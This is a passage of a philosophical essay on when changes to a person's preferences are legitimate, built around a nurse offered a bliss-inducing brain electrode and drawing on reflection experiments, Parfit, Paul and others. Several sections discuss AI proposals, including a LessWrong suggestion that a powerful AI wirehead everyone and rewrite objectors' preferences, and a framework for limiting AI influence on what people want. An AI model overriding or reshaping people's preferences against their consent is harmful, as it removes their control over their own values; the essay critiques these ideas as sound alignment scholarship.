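In the laboratory, people who had broken a standard rule they had accepted were more than three times as likely to change their choice as to drop the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. The few who had accepted an opposite rule dropped it more often, so participants weren't simply following whatever rule appeared on the screen.

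The online results are less encouraging, because people treated independence and its opposite almost identically. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, also reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule. They found that people clearly favoured the standard rule over its opposite for only two of the six rules, the two about A, B and C. They confirmed the result for the second of these rules in a new experiment with 451 people, although the effect was smaller. They suspect that people often can't see why their choices break the more complicated rules. If so, someone who leaves a conflict unresolved may not have rejected anything.

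In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments. The researchers presented the same choice in different ways, pointed out when a student's answers differed, and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later, 46% of these conflicts ended with the student making the two choices match. When the researchers asked the same question about choices that already matched, students changed them only 1.9% of the time, so the question alone rarely made them change their minds.

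When students kept their different choices and gave a reason, 57% of the time they said the two situations really were different, and 25% of the time they said some of the options were equally good to them. The study does not directly report how many students rejected the principle.

One kind of inconsistency persisted despite this reflection. Some students chose differently between two later investments depending on whether they had already turned down a safe one. They did this in about 14% of possible cases at the beginning, and still did at the end of the second session. Inconsistencies across all the principles fell from 22% to 8% on average. Perhaps most of the inconsistencies were slips, but some people do care about what they have turned down.

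Joan's conflict differs from most of these. A student who has misread a lottery has little reason to defend his choice, and a rule about A, B and C is hard to dispute. Joan's refusal concerns everyone she loves, and plenty of people reject the principle that only feelings matter. We might expect people in her position to give up the principle more often, but these experiments didn't test that.

### When a wish and a desire disagree

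Joan's conflict is between a choice and a principle. The psychologist Keith Stanovich applies similar thinking to conflicts between first-order and second-order preferences. He borrows Nozick's term "rational integration" for agreement between the two.

Stanovich imagines a smoker, John, who would prefer to prefer not to smoke. John can ask himself which is stronger, his preference for smoking or his wish not to have that preference. If the wish is stronger, he has confirmed it, and he is more likely to see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. If the preference for smoking is stronger, he probably won't do much about his smoking, and over time he may stop wishing he didn't want to smoke. Either way, his preferences may come to agree.

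Philosophers have often treated a person's highest-order preference as expressing his true self. Stanovich prefers Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to repair their boat at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others, which may be rotten. Similarly, a second-order preference can be the one that needs replacing. The man from the strict church could reach rational integration by losing either his love for his friend or his wish to be rid of it. If he asks himself which he prefers, his answer may come from the same upbringing as the wish.

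Stanovich also thinks that the struggle to integrate preferences can make first-order preferences less stable and more easily swayed by circumstances. If he is right, the surgeon should be careful about asking Joan halfway through her week, because she might be less consistent then than she was before she started thinking.

### The fully informed adviser

Joan still doesn't know what the current feels like, however carefully she thinks. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a test that removes this kind of ignorance. On his account, what is good for a person is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully informed and reasoned without mistakes.

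Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids instead. We can't ask what the informed Lonnie would want for himself, because he doesn't need some things that the actual Lonnie does, such as a doctor's advice. The informed Lonnie's wish is therefore a second-order preference about the desires of his less informed self rather than his own.

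Railton was describing a person's good, which can differ from what she values. To use the test for values, we have to let the adviser care about Joan's friends for their own sake, as well as about Joan. Lewis's condition of vivid imagination gives the adviser the same practical problem of knowing what it would be like to live each possible life.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that this may be impossible, and in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) he recalls his example of a first kiss. Nobody can fully know what each of her possible first kisses would be like, because after a few of them she can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anybody. Joan's adviser has a similar problem. Once she has felt a year of bliss, she can't go back to the ward as a woman who has never felt it, yet that is the life Joan is trying to protect. The adviser could forget each life before trying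 the next, but then she would have to compare lives she didn't remember.

Connie Rosati and Don Loeb raised related doubts in 1995. Rosati also questioned the adviser's authority. To appreciate every life open to Joan, the adviser would need a very different character from Joan's. She would have to be able to enjoy silence, parties, prayer and gambling. Joan might reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so unlike her should determine what is good for her.

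David Enoch asked in 2005 why we should idealise desires at all. It makes sense to replace the battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch determined the time, there would be nothing to repair. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, Enoch sees no reason to improve the desires first, unless we already believe in a right answer that doesn't depend on them.

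Sobel answers that information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object. He imagines a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which is not the one she would get. He also compares idealisation to a careful ice cream tasting, in which people clear their palates between flavours. The organisers want people to taste each flavour as it is, and needn't know in advance which one anyone likes best.

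This is a good reason to tell Joan what the current would be like, but not to make her braver, more patient or more consistent, since none of these would make her picture of the current more accurate. Sobel mentions another possible justification, that a better-informed person is more rational. That justification might also support making her more consistent, but he relies mainly on the first.

Enoch's objection also matters less if we make only the evidential claim. If Joan already has values that don't depend on what she would want under ideal conditions, then we should replace the battery, because her informed wishes would be a better reading of those values. We would still have to explain what makes those values hers, which the adviser couldn't tell us.

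### Errors that fit together

A person can reach equilibrium with mistaken views if they all agree with one another. The man from the strict church might believe that loving another man is wrong, feel disgusted by his love, wish it away and choose to live alone. His principles, judgements and wishes would all support one another. Only his love would conflict with them, and the procedure would give him reason to dismiss it, just as the program dropped the principle about friends.

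Philosophers who defend reflective equilibrium, such as Baumberger and Brun in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, reply that it requires more than a coherent position. A common further condition is that some of the starting judgements must be credible independently of how well they fit with the others. The man's judgement about how he feels when his friend comes into the room might be one of these. It deserves some weight even if nothing else he believes supports it.

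Daniels's background theories can also help. If the man learns that boys brought up in other churches feel the same disgust at eating pork or working on a Saturday, he may suspect that his own disgust comes from his upbringing and tells him little about what is wrong. But this helps only if he accepts the explanation. A man who thinks God gave him the disgust can fit the new facts into his old beliefs, for example by deciding that the other boys had bad teachers.

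These replies make a shared error easier to find, but they don't guarantee that anyone will find it, so the man's peace of mind isn't proof that he has got his values right. Other ways of forming beliefs have the same limitation, so it is hardly a reason to stop thinking.

### Different routes, different values

Even if people make no mistakes, the order in which they think about things might change what they conclude. The churchgoer's case shows how this could happen under coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. He suggested that a very powerful AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had developed further in one another's company.

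The order of two improvements, learning more and becoming more like the person he wishes to be, can change which values the churchgoer ends up with. If he learns more first, he gives up the belief that his love is wrong and no longer wishes to lose it, so he keeps it when he becomes more like that person. If he becomes more like that person first, he loses the love because he still wishes to be rid of it. He may later learn that the belief was false, but by then he may see no reason to want the love back.

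Yudkowsky anticipated that extrapolations might diverge. He called the unpredictability of their results "spread", and wanted the system to act mainly where people's wishes converged. That is a sensible precaution for a machine that might otherwise impose a bad guess on everyone. But it doesn't show which result reflects what the churchgoer values, and even leaving him as he is would affect him and his friend.

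In his 2021 essay "On the limits of idealized values", Joe Carlsmith asks whether an idealised self could settle such questions. He imagines a ghostly version of himself with unlimited time and patience, who can travel anywhere and explore different possible futures. Even this ghost might reach different conclusions depending on how it investigated, and there may be nothing about the actual Carlsmith that determines which conclusion counts. He thinks idealised selves can still be valuable advisers, but that a person may eventually have to choose which of them to listen to.

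Joan could be in a similar position on a smaller scale. If she spends Monday reading philosophers who defend pleasure and Tuesday with a dying patient, she may reach a different view than if she had done them in the reverse order. She could try to correct for this by going over the arguments again in another order. If she keeps reaching the same answer, the order probably isn't the cause, but something that influences her whatever the order, such as her fear of surgery, still could be.

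### Finding a value or making one

If Joan's answer changes during the week, she may have discovered what she valued all along or come to value something new. Benjamin and colleagues asked some of their students which of these had happened. When students changed a choice and gave a reason, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret both answers as signs that the students had come to understand their preferences better. That fits the first answer, but the second sounds more like a new preference. Either answer could be wrong, since people are often mistaken about why they make their choices.

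A better test is whether the same person reaches the same answers after reflecting on two separate occasions. The students who came back gave new first answers and repeated the process. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, first answers agreed between sessions 72.5% of the time, and final answers 77.7% of the time. If reflection had simply uncovered existing preferences, we would expect a larger improvement. Some of the remaining disagreements may have come from boredom, or from options that a student liked equally.

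The increase of about five percentage points still suggests that reflection brought the students slightly closer to something stable. Donald Hubin's account of desire, which Sobel discusses, allows for this. On that account, if a woman is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, that is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Reflection could give her the same kind of sign earlier and with less trouble.

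In unfamiliar situations, people may have fewer existing preferences to discover. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that people facing new and complicated questions construct their preferences rather than simply reveal them, and that reflection helps them turn vague values into definite preferences. The electrode is unfamiliar to Joan. She has loved her friends for years, but she may never have had a preference about how much bliss would make up for losing them.

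What happened during the week can help the surgeon tell the difference. If Joan realises that she pictured the drill whenever she thought about the current, and that without it she is drawn to the offer, she has probably learned something about what she already wanted. Suppose instead that she was torn between two principles that fitted her judgements equally well, read a moving novel about friendship on Friday, and has been certain ever since. Her certainty is real and may last her whole life, but it is weak evidence of what she valued on Thursday, because an operation on her brain could leave her just as certain without giving her any reasons to examine.

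## Preferences that approve of themselves after being changed

Suppose the surgeon ignores Joan's refusal and operates while she is asleep. When he visits her in the clinic a year later, she wants nothing except the current. She tells him that she is glad he operated and that she would hate to go back to caring about her friends.

Joan's earlier wish not to become this woman was some evidence of what she valued. But now she has the opposite wish. It is just as sincere, and unlike before, she knows what the current feels like. Anyone who trusted the earlier wish needs a reason not to trust this one.

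### Wei Dai's argument and the anti-wirehead

In January 2010, a LessWrong contributor proposed that a powerful AI system should put everyone into permanent bliss, or "wirehead" them, and change the preferences of anyone who objected. Another contributor, Wei Dai, argued that people who have never been wireheaded don't know what it is like, so they shouldn't be so sure they prefer to do without it. He didn't defend the use of force, but suggested that a well-meaning AI system might work out what people would want if they knew, and tell them that they would accept wireheading.

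Sotala wrote *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* in reply, but at first he misreported Dai's argument. He described Dai as claiming that we might be mistaken about what we want now because our wireheaded selves would probably prefer to be wireheaded. Dai objected, and Sotala added a correction. In Dai's version, Joan learns something and then decides, whereas in the version Sotala attacked, the surgeon changes what she wants before asking her opinion.

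Sotala's best argument against that version is the "anti-wirehead". Someone rewires a man so that he is in excruciating pain but wants to stay that way. If the pain ever stops, he compulsively tries to bring it back. He would presumably say he had been wrong to refuse the operation, but hardly anyone would think his approval made the operation acceptable.

A defender of wireheading could answer that Joan is in bliss and this man is in agony. That difference is important, but it has nothing to do with approval, since both approve. The defender would have to argue that the bliss makes up for the friends Joan has lost, which was the original disagreement.

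### Two flavours of ice cream

The anti-wirehead is not a problem for Dai's own version, because someone who merely learned what constant agony felt like would still refuse it. Dai gave Sotala a more ordinary example. You haven't tasted either the red or the blue ice cream, and you pick the red because you like the colour. An AI system then tells you that you would choose the blue if you knew how they tasted.

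Sotala agreed that he would switch, but said he would still want what he had wanted all along, the better ice cream, and would only have learned which one it was. Someone who wanted the best ice cream that wasn't blue would stick with the red. Joan may similarly want the happiest life she can have without an electrode. If so, learning how good the current feels need not change her mind.

One commenter called this kind of preference neurotic, arguing that most people would welcome one slight improvement in their minds after another until they were a step away from wireheading and saw no reason to stop. But a man who is always willing to stay up for ten more minutes can still have a good reason not to stay up until dawn. And if each improvement made Joan care slightly less about her friends, she would have different standards by the last step than she had at the first.

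Sotala also doubted that a memory of the current would change Joan's preferences, since she already knows it would be the best feeling of her life. He argued that if the memory brought no emotion or longing, she would only have the same information in a different form. Dai replied that she doesn't know how good "best" is. The German patient's request for a higher voltage the next day suggests that such memories can affect what people want, whether by teaching them something or by giving them a craving.

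### Which changes count as corrections

Dai tried to separate corrections from other changes by listing eight ways a person's wants can change. He took most of them from another commenter. The examples below show how the list might apply to Joan.

| Kind of change | Dai's verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what follows from what she already knows | Acceptable | She realises that a lifelong current means missing her sister's wedding |
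| Learning something new | Acceptable | She hears that some patients found stimulation unpleasant |
| Correcting an old mistake in her reasoning | Acceptable | She notices that she counted the same risk twice |
| Forgetting something | Depends | She forgets a quarrel and wants to see an old friend again |
| Making a new mistake in her reasoning | Unacceptable | She miscalculates the odds of an infection and accepts |
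| Accidental physical change | Unacceptable | A head injury leaves her indifferent to her patients |
| Deliberate physical change | Depends | She has the electrode implanted |
| Anything else | Depends | She grows fond of a dull colleague |

The list doesn't settle how to judge the electrode itself, which is a deliberate physical change. Dai counted his own proposal as learning something new. But if Joan can learn what the current feels like only by receiving it, she can't get the information without the physical change, and the list doesn't settle how to judge the two together.

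Sotala wasn't sure that even the first three kinds of change are acceptable if the person doesn't want them. For example, a widow may prefer not to find out whether her husband was faithful. Another commenter thought that only informed consent beforehand could justify rewiring someone's brain. Dai said he had never suggested forcing anyone.

### Whether Joan can be wrong about what she wants

Sotala's title makes a stronger claim, that a person can't be wrong about what she wants. A commenter pointed out that comparing earlier wants with later ones doesn't establish this. Gazzaniga's patient, who said he was going to get a Coke, seems to have been wrong about what he wanted at that moment.

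Sotala conceded part of the point, agreeing that people can be mistaken about what they want in a broad sense. In everyday speech, "I was wrong about wanting that" often means "I failed to predict what I would want after trying it." He had meant "want" more narrowly, but the commenter's objection applies to that sense too.

The commenter who raised the sushi lover as an objection also described a committed vegetarian. Someone forces him to eat beef, and he likes it so much that he can't stop eating it, although this greatly distresses him. It seems natural to say that the sushi lover was wrong to refuse sushi but the vegetarian was right to refuse beef. Both now strongly want the food they once refused, but only the vegetarian wishes he didn't. His second-order preference survived the change, so it still supports his original refusal. Joan has no such regret after her operation, because the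 surgeon changed her second-order preferences too.

### Parfit's drug and preferences about a whole life

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) describes a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake up every morning badly wanting another dose. He uses it to attack theories that measure how well a life goes by adding up satisfied desires and subtracting frustrated ones. Suppose you want each dose with a strength of 10 and always get it, and you mind being addicted with a strength of 2. Every day of addiction adds 8 to your total, so these theories imply that whoever got you addicted did you a favour.

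Parfit argues that we can't solve this problem by ignoring every desire that a person would rather not have. A woman in agony desperately wants the agony to stop. She would also rather not have this desire, because if she didn't mind her state, it wouldn't be painful. If we ignored her desire, we would have to conclude that the agony wasn't bad for her, which is absurd.

Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. According to Parfit, we can ignore the cravings each morning because you already took them into account when you formed these preferences.

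Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, objects that it isn't clear which preferences are global. You could also consider this morning's injection as a whole, and then the craving would count. He also doubts that the case is possible. If you badly want the injection, know you are getting it and still want it as you get it, it is hard to see how you could feel no pleasure. And if you do enjoy it, the habit is no worse than wanting a coffee every morning. Heathwood compares your wish to be cured to the guilt that a religious upbringing makes someone feel about innocent pleasures.

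The case may be less strange than he thinks if Berridge is right that people can "want" things they don't like. But Heathwood's comparison is a good reason not to assume that a preference about one's whole life must be wiser than a craving, since the man from the strict church has that kind of preference too.

Parfit's solution works for Joan only if the electrode leaves her global preference unchanged. Suppose the electrode makes her crave the current, but she still wishes, all things considered, that she were back on the ward. Her global preference is against the electrode both before and after the operation, so Parfit's view implies that the surgeon has harmed her. But if the electrode also changes her global preference, she prefers her old life before the operation and her new life after it.

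Parfit discusses a milder version of this problem. He could spend the evening reading *King Lear* or go to a party, and he wouldn't regret either choice. If we looked only at the preferences he ended up with, each evening would have been better than the other. He suggests comparing how strong the preferences would be. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, then *King Lear* gives him the better evening.

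Parfit's rule is sensible for a choice between two ordinary evenings. But a surgeon who can make Joan glad can presumably make her gladder still, until she prefers the clinic more strongly than she ever preferred her friends. The rule would then imply that the electrode gives her the better life.

### Replacing a desire with an easier one

People can also change their desires without an electrode. *Hidden Desires* (Yu, 2022) discusses Dale Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests and become one, or take a pill that makes her want just as strongly to remain a pilot. She would get what she wanted either way, but most people think she should take the tests.

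Dorsey's explanation is that Faith's reasons of self-interest depend on what she wants now, and she has no such reason to change what she wants. Yu thinks this goes too far. He describes a man who is miserable because he wants to be taller, and who would be much better off if he came to like his height. It seems obvious that he has a reason to change his desire.

Yu suggests instead that Faith has other desires that are easy to overlook. She probably doesn't want a drug to change her mind, and she probably has a second-order preference to keep the ambitions that make her who she is. Suppose her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and her wish to keep that desire has a strength of 3. If she takes the tests, she satisfies both, for a total of 8. If she takes the pill, she satisfies a new desire of strength 5 but frustrates her wish to keep the old one, which subtracts 3 and leaves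 a total of 2.

Now suppose the pill also makes her glad to have lost the old desire. If this new wish has a strength of 3, the pill's total rises to 5, and the tests are still better. If its strength is 6, both options total 8. Yu accepts that they would be equally good for her, though he thinks she might still have other reasons to refuse the pill, such as self-respect. But at a strength of 7 the pill would be better, so anyone who could make the pill strong enough could make the calculation favor removing her old desire.

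Heathwood accepts even this. He imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, a new career and new friends, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all. You would never see your old friends again, but you would stop missing them. Heathwood believes the new life would be better for you if it satisfied more of your desires. He also says that he would turn down the offer and that doing so doesn't seem irrational. If he is right, it need not be a mistake for Joan to refuse an electrode that would be good for her, because she cares about things other than her own good.

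*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case, an operation that makes a person want everything that actually happens. She is never frustrated, but she welcomes every injustice in the world and has no motivation to do anything. If we judge the operation by the desires she has afterwards, it could hardly have gone better. Judging by earlier desires has the opposite fault. People are less likely to get something once they stop wanting it, so almost every change would look like a mistake, including giving up the desires we had as children.

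The paper also rejects the idea that new desires should at least fit coherently with old ones, because an adult's desires are hardly a coherent development of what she wanted at five, and someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. It proposes instead that satisfying a desire does a person more good the more its object deserves to be desired. What deserves to be desired can depend on who desires it, since dog food deserves to be desired by a dog but not by its owner.

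This gives the right answer about welcoming injustice, but it helps less with Joan, because someone who thinks bliss is the most desirable thing will say the electrode has given her the desire she ought to have.

### Sour grapes

A fox in a fable can't reach some grapes, so he decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is about such preferences, which philosophers call adaptive. A person stops wanting something because she can't have it, usually without noticing why. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what she can get. An injured dancer who sets out to love teaching is planning her character, while one who decides that dancing was always silly is more like the fox.

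Luc Bovens argued in 1992 that a new preference should be judged by how well it fits the person's other attitudes. The fox still likes sweet grapes and has learned nothing new about these ones, so his new opinion of them doesn't fit his other attitudes. But an electrode that changed enough of Joan's attitudes would give her a new set that fitted together perfectly.

People can also apply the idea too widely. Many disabled people say they are content with their lives and don't wish to be different, and others often dismiss this as an adaptive preference. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes objects that such dismissals tend to assume what they are supposed to show, which is that disability makes people worse off. If we discounted people's satisfaction whenever we thought their circumstances were bad, nobody could ever show us that we were wrong about them.

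We can accept Barnes's argument without trusting Joan's approval in the clinic. A woman who loses her sight may come to like her life or go on hating it, and people in her position report both, so we learn something about her life when she says she is content. Joan would have said she was content whatever her life in the clinic was like, because the surgeon designed the electrode to make her say so.

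### Choosing to become someone else

Before the operation, Joan might ask people who already have the electrode. L. A. Paul describes a similar situation in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, in which you can become a vampire and all your friends who have done it tell you that it is wonderful but that no human could understand what it is like.

Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches you something you couldn't have learned any other way and changes what you care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. You can't tell how much you will value such an experience by imagining it beforehand. You also can't simply rely on your present preferences, because you may not keep them. Paul suggests that you can still choose rationally by asking whether you want to discover what the new life would be like and who you would become.

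That suggestion lets Joan refuse without claiming to know how good the bliss is. She might also accept out of curiosity, so accepting wouldn't show that she valued bliss more than her friends. But Paul's problem is only about the parts of a life that Joan can't imagine. She knows that she would never visit her patients again, and she can refuse for that reason, just as a man who has promised to look after his mother can refuse to become a vampire without knowing what blood would taste like to him.

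The enthusiasm of friends who have become vampires should not much impress someone deciding whether to become one. If the change makes everybody love being a vampire, her friends would have praised it however much they had lost.

### Approval beforehand

These cases suggest three possible tests of whether a change in someone's preferences is legitimate: she approved of it beforehand, she approves of it afterwards, or it came about through reasons and information.

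Requiring people to approve changes to their preferences beforehand protects Joan from the surgeon and Faith from anyone who might slip the pill into her coffee. But if a six-year-old boy who wants to be an astronaut would refuse to give up that ambition, the requirement would also stop him from later becoming a happy carpenter.

People can also approve of changes that turn out badly. A commenter on Sotala's post imagined a woman, Jane, who wants to want to exercise. She alters her preferences but gets the setting wrong, and ends up on a treadmill day and night. The exercise gives her no pleasure, but she doesn't want to get off or undo the change. Jane approved of wanting more exercise, not of this result, so we could require her to approve of the exact outcome. But then she would have to know the outcome in advance, which Paul thinks is sometimes impossible.

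Another commenter suggested applying the test repeatedly. A person would change only in ways she wanted, then in ways her new self wanted, and so on until she wanted no further change. The commenter noted that the result would probably depend on the order of the changes. Someone else objected that he wouldn't trust the opinions of the person his ideal self would want to become.

### Approval afterwards

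The anti-wirehead shows that approving of a change afterwards isn't enough to make it legitimate. Later approval is still a natural test, because people often judge a school or a marriage by whether they are glad of it in the end. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes a version of this test in a proposal for limiting how AI systems change what people want. It describes a person's preferences as developing over time, partly in response to such systems. At the end of a chosen period, the person judges the whole course of events by the preferences she has then, and her dissatisfaction must not exceed a set limit.

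Joan would have no complaints, so the electrode would pass this test. Kanwal and Tran add four other requirements, and two of them wouldn't stop the surgeon either. One forbids a system from making a person's factual beliefs less accurate, but the electrode can leave Joan's beliefs unchanged. Another limits conflict between the different levels of a person's preferences, such as urges, goals and values, but Joan would have less of this conflict than almost anyone because she would want only the current.

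The requirement that would most clearly rule out the electrode limits how far a system may move a person's preferences. It compares her expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as the system leaving her alone. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, and B is the total amount of influence allowed, then

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

Because the distances add up, a lasting change uses more of the allowance than a brief one of the same size. A change of size 1 that lasts 24 months uses 24, as much as a change of size 12 that lasts two months. Kanwal and Tran also limit Δ at each moment. They intend this to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any one time. The electrode moves Joan very far from the baseline for life, so it would break both limits unless they were extremely high.

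Finally, a system that is unsure what a person wants should keep her options open. This counts strongly against putting Joan in a clinic bed for life while she still has mixed feelings. It would count for less afterwards, when her wishes were no longer in doubt.

If the limit on influence takes leaving people alone as its baseline, it protects a heroin addict's craving just as it protects Joan's friendships. Kanwal and Tran admit that this baseline is inadequate for addiction, and that someone has to decide which changes count as improvements. They offer a sketch and don't specify how large any of the limits should be.

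Joan's approval afterwards is also no evidence of what she valued before the operation. The electrode would have made her approve no matter what she had valued, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Her refusal was better evidence, because a nurse with different values might have accepted.

This doesn't settle what the surgeon should do now. The woman in the clinic may really value the current, and if he removed the electrode, he would override her wishes a second time.

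### Reasons and information

The remaining test is based on how the change came about. Both the electrode and the anti-wirehead's operation fail it, because neither gives anyone a reason to want anything. The test also fits a common reaction that Yu describes. Few people mind coming to love classical music because their friends keep playing it to them, but many would be uneasy if they found out that a drug had caused the change.

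People grow to love music, places and one another mostly through familiarity rather than reasons, and it would be strange to call all of these changes illegitimate. Medicine provides an even clearer example. A depressed father may lose all interest in his children and get it back after taking a drug for a month. He was given no argument for loving them, but hardly anyone would think he should distrust his love.

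| Change | Approved beforehand | Approved afterwards | Came through reasons or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan gets the electrode against her will | No | Yes | No |
| A surgeon makes a man want agony | No | Yes | No |
| A boy gives up wanting to be an astronaut | No | Yes | Partly |
| A depressed father takes a drug and cares about his children again | Yes | Yes | No |
| The man from the strict church takes a pill and stops loving his friend | Yes | Yes | No |

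Combining the tests doesn't solve the problem, because they give the same three results for the father and the churchgoer. Yet many people would welcome the father's change and regret the churchgoer's. The father would still want the drug if he knew more about his illness and his children, whereas the churchgoer's approval depends on a belief he might give up.

So it may be better to ask whether a person's approval beforehand would survive better information. This is close to what Dai was asking about Joan's refusal. The surgeon can't test this by giving her the full electrode, because it would change her answer whether or not it taught her anything. But if Sotala is right that enjoying and seeking depend on separate systems, the surgeon could in principle give her one day of a current that produced only the enjoyment, then switch it off. Nobody knows how to do this cleanly, and the memory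 might leave her with a craving anyway. But if she went home, thought about it for a month and still said no, it would be much harder to claim that she was refusing only because she didn't know what the enjoyment was like.
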